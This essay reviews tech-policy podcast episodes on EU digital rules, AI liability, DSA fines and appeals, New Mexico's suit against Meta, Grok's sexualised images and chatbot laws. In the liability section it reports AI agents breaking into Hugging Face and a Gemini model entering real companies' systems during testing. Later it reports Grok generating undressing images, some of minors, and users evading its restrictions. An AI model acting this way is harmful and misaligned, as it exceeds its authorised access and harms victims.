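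The changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation that month, when Jahangir, Hendrix and Faler (2026) collected reactions at the conference for *Taking the Temperature of Tech Policy Debates in Brussels at CPDP*. Oliver Marsh of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch said that some panels on the omnibus examined single articles in detail while others debated whether EU lawmaking was failing altogether. He wasn't sure they were "having the same discussion".

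Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, thought the rollback charge fit particular clauses but not the whole package. When Jahangir asked whether the simplification would gut privacy protections, he replied, "It might be true." He liked the proposals on scientific research and could accept those on cookie banners with some adjustment, but he objected to a new definition of personal data, which might undermine years of court rulings on what the law covers.

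Paul De Hert, who founded the conference, complained that European firms stayed away from it and had negotiated the omnibus through "political secret back doors". Commission officials did attend, to defend the omnibus against the charge that they had skipped a proper impact assessment. De Hert thought their arguments "had some weight", though he didn't say he agreed with them. None of those officials speaks in the episode, so listeners hear only his rough summary of their argument, which was that assessment involves more than counting costs and continues through long consultation with the groups affected.

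### How much evidence lawmakers need

De Hert also repeated a common complaint that the Commission lacked evidence for the omnibus. Paul Nemitz, a retired Commission official who led the work on the GDPR, said in *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship* (Hendrix, 2026) that the proposals were "largely not based on empirics" and catered to a feeling of overregulation that American companies had long encouraged. He rejected the idea that strict digital rules are a left-wing project, since a conservative commissioner, Viviane Reding, had pushed the GDPR through. He thought the difference now was that Parliament was much more right-wing.

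Nemitz had come on to discuss a book he co-wrote, which objects to the demand for "evidence-based legislation". He said that "evidence" could mean the best available knowledge, including scientific theory, or only harm that people have already observed. He argued that if lawmakers insist on observed harm while a technology moves fast, the law will come after the catastrophe. He feared the end of democracy, which he thought would be very hard to reverse once a government could watch everyone. He therefore wanted lawmakers to act on a serious danger when scientific argument supports it, even if nobody has seen it happen. He cited civilian nuclear power as a precedent, saying that safety laws came before the power stations.

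This seems inconsistent with his complaint about the omnibus. Nemitz wanted data before lawmakers loosened a rule but thought good reasoning was enough to impose one. He could defend the difference by saying that a needless rule is easier to reverse than the loss of democracy. That argument works for mass surveillance but less well for most of the duties the omnibus postponed, which concern decisions such as hiring and credit. Mistakes in those decisions can seriously harm people without doing irreversible damage to democracy. Hendrix didn't raise the inconsistency.

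### Dependence on American AI

Rules give Europe limited power over AI if American companies own the best models and the data centres that run them. In June 2026 eight people, including researchers and investors, published *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which Europe loses access to the best American models in 2029 and its economy then declines. Within days of its publication, the US banned the export of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

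In *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, Jahangir (2026) brought together Maximilian Negele of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, one of the scenario's writers, and Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to AI Now. The two disagreed and debated each other, which guests on the omnibus episodes mostly did not.

Both guests thought Europe was dangerously dependent. Negele distinguished competitiveness (how much economic value Europe creates) from sovereignty (whether "somebody else [can] pull the rug from under you"). He wanted far more computing capacity in Europe, and would let American companies build it if European ones wouldn't. Europe could then threaten to shut down the American companies' data centres if Washington cut off Europe's access to models.

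Kaltheuner replied that the scenario's target, about 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2031, would take as much extra electricity as Germany used in 2024. The scenario also depended on several guesses all being right: that larger models would keep improving, that the leaders would stay ahead, and that most of the profit would come from the most advanced models. If cheaper models became good enough for most work, the money would go to the owners of the data centres, who under this plan would be largely American. Kaltheuner also doubted that mutual dependence would restrain the US government, recalling that Germany and its neighbours had thought the gas and oil trade would restrain Russia.

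Negele accepted that this was only one scenario, but said computing capacity would matter even if models became interchangeable, because it limits how much anyone can run them.

Kaltheuner proposed opening up the market instead, for example by asking whether one company should be allowed to sell cloud services, models and finished applications at once. She used DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, to show why European models alone wouldn't be enough. DeepL trains its own models in Europe, but it signed an agreement with Amazon's cloud business because no European provider could serve its customers worldwide as well as Amazon could.

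The export ban is good evidence of the problem both guests described, but weak evidence for either of their solutions. More data centres in Europe would not have restored access to Fable 5 unless the threat to close them had changed minds in Washington. Nor would a more open cloud market, though it might have made switching to another model easier. Neither guest treated the AI Act as Europe's main obstacle. Negele's proposed reforms concerned investment capital, company law and hiring, which suggests that the omnibus addressed a fairly small part of what holds European AI companies back.

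### Who pays when AI causes harm

By October 2026 the debate had extended to AI agents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Google had disclosed that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) found that legal experts were doubtful about how far the EU's powers reached in such cases. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to models that a company has put on the EU market, so it is unclear how far they cover a model still in testing.

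In the 18 October episode, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) noted that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin that week that the Act was sufficient for autonomous agents. Jahangir's first guest was Risto Uuk, who runs European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

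Uuk gave the Commission some credit for asking companies to explain their safety practices about three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The news service MLex had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among those companies. Such requests can eventually lead to fines. But Uuk also said several members of Parliament believed that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies run risky experiments.

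Fines would not close that gap, because they don't compensate anyone. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to claim compensation, then dropped it from its 2025 work programme. Jahangir's second guest, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament and discussed what the withdrawal had left uncovered. He and the German conservative Axel Voss had already asked the Commission to put an updated version into its next simplification package (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*). The Digital Omnibus did not include it. In December 2025 Parliament's legal affairs committee decided against suing the Commission over the withdrawal (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

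Suppose a health app built on another company's model tells a user to stop taking a heart medicine, and the user has a stroke. In an ordinary negligence claim, the user must prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused the stroke. The app's seller can blame the model, and the model's developer can blame how the seller used it. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* points out that victims can't see the logs, documentation or system updates that would show who was responsible.

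The withdrawn directive would have made it easier for the user to prove their case. If the app counted as high-risk, a court could have ordered the companies to hand over evidence. If the user then showed that the app company had broken a relevant safety duty, the court could have presumed that this led to the bad advice unless the company proved otherwise. The user would still have had to establish fault, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

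The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU did pass, is better for this user. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*. The user must show that the app was defective and caused the stroke, but not that anyone was careless. The app company can't avoid liability by blaming its supplier. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries even if it wasn't at fault. The user could also sue the developer if the model itself was defective.

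The product rules do not cover purely financial losses, such as the money the user would have lost if the app had instead talked them into buying a useless insurance policy. Hugging Face could not claim under these rules either, because only individuals can. The withdrawn directive would have covered financial losses and business victims wherever national law did, although claimants would still have had to prove fault.

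Improve the News' *EC Tech Commissioner to be Questioned on AI Liability Directive* summarises opponents' case that the AI Act and the product rules already give enough protection, and that another layer of liability rules would discourage innovation and burden small firms. That argument is persuasive for the stroke but much less so for the insurance policy or the break-in. New rules could also help small firms. CEPA warns that a start-up may have to accept contract terms that make it pay when a developer's model causes harm, so a law against such terms would protect it. The withdrawn directive would not have done that, because it dealt only with claims outside contracts.

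Its supporters sometimes oversold it too. Voss defended the directive as a way to bring together 27 national liability laws, according to Stieffatre in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. But the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Liability Directive Executive Summary* notes that the text set only a minimum, so countries could have kept rules more favorable to claimants. The summary argues that the directive was too weak because it underestimated how hard it is to get usable evidence out of an opaque AI system. A July 2025 study for Parliament went further and recommended making companies liable for harm from high-risk AI without proof of fault.

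Nobody from business was on the October episode to argue against new rules, and the Commission's view came secondhand from Jahangir and Uuk. None of the year's other European episodes discussed here had a serving Commission official or anyone from a leading AI developer as a guest either.

Four days after the episode, Parliament debated the same question. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended its decision to withdraw the directive. The Socialists wanted the directive back, while the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a new law that would also cover testing and development, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only van Sparrentak's proposal would squarely address the break-ins. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who had led Parliament's work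 on the AI omnibus, said the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet" and that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Industry is not united on this either. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

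## Harms from social media, image generators and chatbots

Before chatbots became a concern, the podcast covered how to protect children online without exposing everyone's private messages. In February 2022 Hendrix discussed the EARN IT Act with Nathalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights, which grades technology companies on human rights. The bill would have narrowed platforms' protection under Section 230 so that victims and states could sue over child sexual abuse material. Maréchal opposed it because of its effects on privacy and encryption. End-to-end encryption prevents even the company carrying a message from reading it, so a company that feared lawsuits over material it couldn't see might have stopped encrypting. That Congress ended without passing the bill, but the same argument came up again later.

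In the same episode, Yaël Eisenstat and Nils Gilman of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, discussed how technology companies use the promise of endless innovation to avoid rules on existing harms. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws also appealed to innovation.

### The fine on X

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions and let users contest them. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks they create for elections, children and public debate, and must give outside researchers access to data. The European Commission supervises these companies and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

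On 5 December 2025 the Commission imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million, on X. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists the breaches. X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and exposed them to impersonation scams. Its public record of advertisements was opaque and unreliable. X also obstructed researchers seeking public data.

Researchers' access matters because outsiders find things that platforms don't report. The Spanish fact-checking group Maldita found TikTok accounts in 18 countries posting AI-generated protest videos for money. A viewer can report a single video, but researchers have to compare many accounts to show that the videos are part of a business.

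Hendrix (2025) introduced an interview with Joris van Hoboken of the University of Amsterdam, *Unpacking the Politics of the EU's €120M Fine of Musk’s X*, by noting that Elon Musk, who owns X, was calling for the abolition of the EU within a day of the fine. President Trump called the fine censorship. A few weeks later the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton.

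The censorship charge doesn't fit this decision well. None of the breaches concerned posts that X had failed to remove, and X could comply without deleting anything. But the DSA also covers illegal content, and the Commission hasn't finished its wider investigation of X, so a later decision could raise free speech questions more directly.

X appealed in February 2026 but also offered changes. It relabelled its checkmarks from "verified" to "premium" and promised researchers better access. The Commission accepted the plan in July and gave X six months to carry it out, subject to an independent audit, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

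In September the US Justice Department asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X's appeal. It said the Commission was trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). This objection is separate from the charge of censorship, and it is weak in X's case because the DSA covers services offered to people in the EU wherever the company is based. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine in court.

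### Appeals against platforms' decisions

The DSA also gives users a remedy that doesn't depend on the Commission. They can take complaints about moderation to one of several independent bodies certified by national regulators. In October, Jahangir (2025) discussed this remedy in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* with Thomas Hughes, who heads one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, and Paddy Leerssen of the DSA Observatory. Leerssen explained that a deleted post or suspended account is rarely worth the cost of going to court.

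A user first complains to the platform about content it removed, or content it left up after the user reported it. If that fails, the user can go to the centre for free. The centre asks the platform for the content and checks the decision against the platform's rules, taking account of human rights. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default. Its rulings are not binding, but platforms must engage with the process in good faith.

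Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) covers 1,565 decisions, of which 77% went against the platform. Most of these were default decisions, made without reviewing the content, which accounted for 52% of the total. When the centre could review the content, it agreed with the user only slightly more than half the time, overturning the platform's decision in 25% of all cases and upholding it in 23%.

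Account suspensions show how much default decisions can distort the overturn rate. In its first report, Appeals Centre Europe said it had overturned more than 90% of suspensions, often because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, describes fewer than 150 suspensions that the centre was able to examine, of which it overturned only 35%.

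The results of appeals can't show how often platforms make mistakes, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 20,000 of them wrongly. If 600 of the wronged users appeal, along with 400 whose posts did break the rules, a perfect appeals body will overturn 60% of the decisions it reviews, even though the platform's error rate is 2%. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. For the same reason, that figure can't be read as the platforms' overall error rate.

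Jahangir asked the guests about American claims that the DSA is a censorship law. Hughes replied that the centre more often told platforms to restore material than to remove it, and that the two were about even when default decisions were excluded. Leerssen agreed that most cases protected speech. Later figures support their argument less. In the year to March 2026, the centre overturned 1,714 platform decisions after review, roughly three-quarters of which had left content up.

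One reason is that three organisations submitted more than 1,000 disputes about such content, according to Hughes (2026) in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*. The better answer to the censorship charge is that the centre applies the platforms' own rules and cannot force them to remove anything.

Jahangir also raised YouTube's complaint that the centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards for sharing data. With nobody from YouTube there to reply, Hughes called the complaint "disingenuous and misleading" and said Meta, Pinterest and TikTok had signed data agreements much faster.

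Users who win an appeal against a social media platform may see no change. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. TikTok ultimately handled the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in around 13%.

### New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta

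Courts can order changes that an appeals body can only recommend. On 24 March 2026, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had wilfully broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. The penalty was $375 million, based on the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation. A month later, in *Attorney General Raúl Torrez on What's Next in New Mexico's Case*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Torrez, who had brought the lawsuit.

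Torrez had accused Meta of telling the public that its platforms were safe while knowing that they helped adults exploit children sexually. The lawsuit therefore concerned Meta's own statements and designs as well as users' posts, and in 2024 the court rejected Meta's defence under Section 230. Torrez said his case was easier to prove in one respect than the lawsuit that ended in a Los Angeles verdict the next day, because New Mexico only had to show that Meta had misled the market about a danger it knew of. The Los Angeles plaintiffs had to show that the product's design had harmed them individually.

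Meta said it would appeal, that it worked hard to keep people safe, and that it was open about how difficult it was to find and remove bad actors. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that abuse occurred, since a company can honestly admit that its safeguards sometimes fail, but it is weaker against evidence that Meta's staff knew of dangers its public statements played down. Torrez said the contrast between what staff knew and what Meta said publicly persuaded the jury more than any single piece of evidence.

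Hendrix asked about privacy, and whether others could use the same reasoning against news organisations or anyone who uses algorithms. Torrez compared the case to older lawsuits against makers of cars, drugs and tobacco, but did not say whether the reasoning would apply to news organisations. The deception claim would pose little risk to a newspaper that had told no lies about its product. The state's second claim, that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, does not depend on a lie and so could apply more widely.

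Torrez also wanted Meta to stop using end-to-end encryption for minors' messages, because predators use private chats to groom children. He did not object to encrypted conversations between adults, but Meta can treat children differently only if it estimates adults' ages as well. Torrez wanted those estimates to be at least 95% accurate, which could still mean misjudging one user in twenty. An adult mistaken for a child would lose encryption.

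Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute and Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology disagreed about age verification on the podcast's January 2026 panel on child online safety. How much an age check affects free speech depends largely on what it restricts. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, which states may bar children from viewing. Social networks mostly carry speech that children may lawfully read, so an age check there is harder to justify.

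A judge heard the nuisance claim without a jury in May. In August he ruled for the state and again rejected Meta's Section 230 defence. The new award is $567 million, to address harm to young people's mental health, which brings the total to $942 million, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice. The judge also ordered Meta to limit how long teenagers can use its apps and to stop recommending their accounts to adult strangers, according to Question Everything's *Judge Compares Meta to a Factory Emitting ‘Noxious Pollution’* (2026). Torrez had told Hendrix in April that this phase would probably affect Meta's behaviour more than the jury's verdict would.

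### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to put people in bikinis, and Grok complied with about one in five. The Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls aged about 12 to 16, but it did so at a user's request, so the apology was poor evidence of xAI's intentions.

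In *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (4 January), Hendrix (2026) asked Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University which laws applied to the images Grok generated. US law treats such images very differently depending on who is in them and how explicit they are.

| Image | Position in US law in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| A real child's photograph altered into sexual abuse material | A federal crime for about 30 years; appeals courts have generally rejected free speech defences |
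| Sexual material showing a wholly invented child | Protected speech unless obscene; prosecutors have used an obscenity law in at least six cases |
| An explicit deepfake of a real adult, published without consent | A crime under the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 and many state laws |
| A real adult edited into a bikini | Often not clearly illegal |
| Explicit material showing an invented adult | Generally legal unless obscene |

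The courts distinguish between the first two rows because an altered photograph harms a real child, even if nobody touched the child. Victims told Pfefferkorn and her colleagues that they had missed school and feared the images would follow them into college and jobs. The fourth row describes much of what Grok produced. In *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, Pfefferkorn acknowledged that many of the images might not be illegal.

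The users were the easiest to hold liable, and Pfefferkorn was surprised that they made these requests under their own account names. The laws against intimate deepfakes mainly target the person who publishes or threatens to publish an image. xAI was also at risk, because Section 230 doesn't protect companies from federal criminal law, including the laws on child sexual abuse material. Section 230 is also less certain to protect xAI from civil lawsuits over these images than over ordinary posts, because it covers content that others provide and Grok makes the images itself.

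Pfefferkorn doubted that prosecutors would act against the company. The government had rarely enforced these laws against platforms, and it had moved many child exploitation investigators to immigration work. Musk's ties to the Trump administration made a prosecution even less likely.

From 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act also required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's report. Pfefferkorn welcomed the requirement but worried that people would use it against lawful material, since Trump had said he would use the law himself. The requirement also applies only after someone has published an image. Platforms can automatically block known abuse images by matching them against a database, but image generators produce new ones that aren't in it.

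Preventing Grok from making the images would be better, but the law hinders testing. A developer who prompts a model to see whether it will produce child sexual abuse material may commit one crime by requesting it and another by possessing the result. Pfefferkorn wanted Congress to create a legal way to run such tests. Her proposal would help a careful company, but it would not have stopped Grok from answering requests that its operators could already see on X.

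Foreign governments acted faster than Washington. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, while France and Britain opened investigations. Lawfare reported that Grok's operators announced restrictions about two weeks after the controversy began, but some users could still get around them. It also found that California's attorney general was then the only American law enforcer to have opened an investigation. PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* reported that X also said it would block such edits where they were illegal. That policy didn't cover edits allowed by the gaps in local law shown in the table. Minnesota and the EU later banned undressing tools themselves, which avoids having to judge each picture.

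### Companion chatbots

Laws on sexual images don't help when the harm comes from conversations with a chatbot. Torrez told Hendrix that he was worried about chatbots presenting themselves to children as counsellors, friends or romantic partners, and that his office was investigating AI companies. His approach to Meta could work against a company that falsely advertised such a chatbot as safe, but it would be less useful against one that made no claims about safety.

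In September 2025 the podcast covered California's bills to regulate AI companions and the lobbying over them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one of the bills, SB 243, the next month. It requires companies to tell users that a companion is not human if they might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If companies know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue. A year after its California coverage, the podcast returned to state chatbot rules with an episode on Virginia.

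Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual conversations. He feared that it would amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots. The fear was reasonable, because no developer can guarantee what a chatbot will say in every conversation. But the law he signed relies mostly on warnings and emergency procedures, and a company can comply while still designing a companion to keep a lonely teenager talking.
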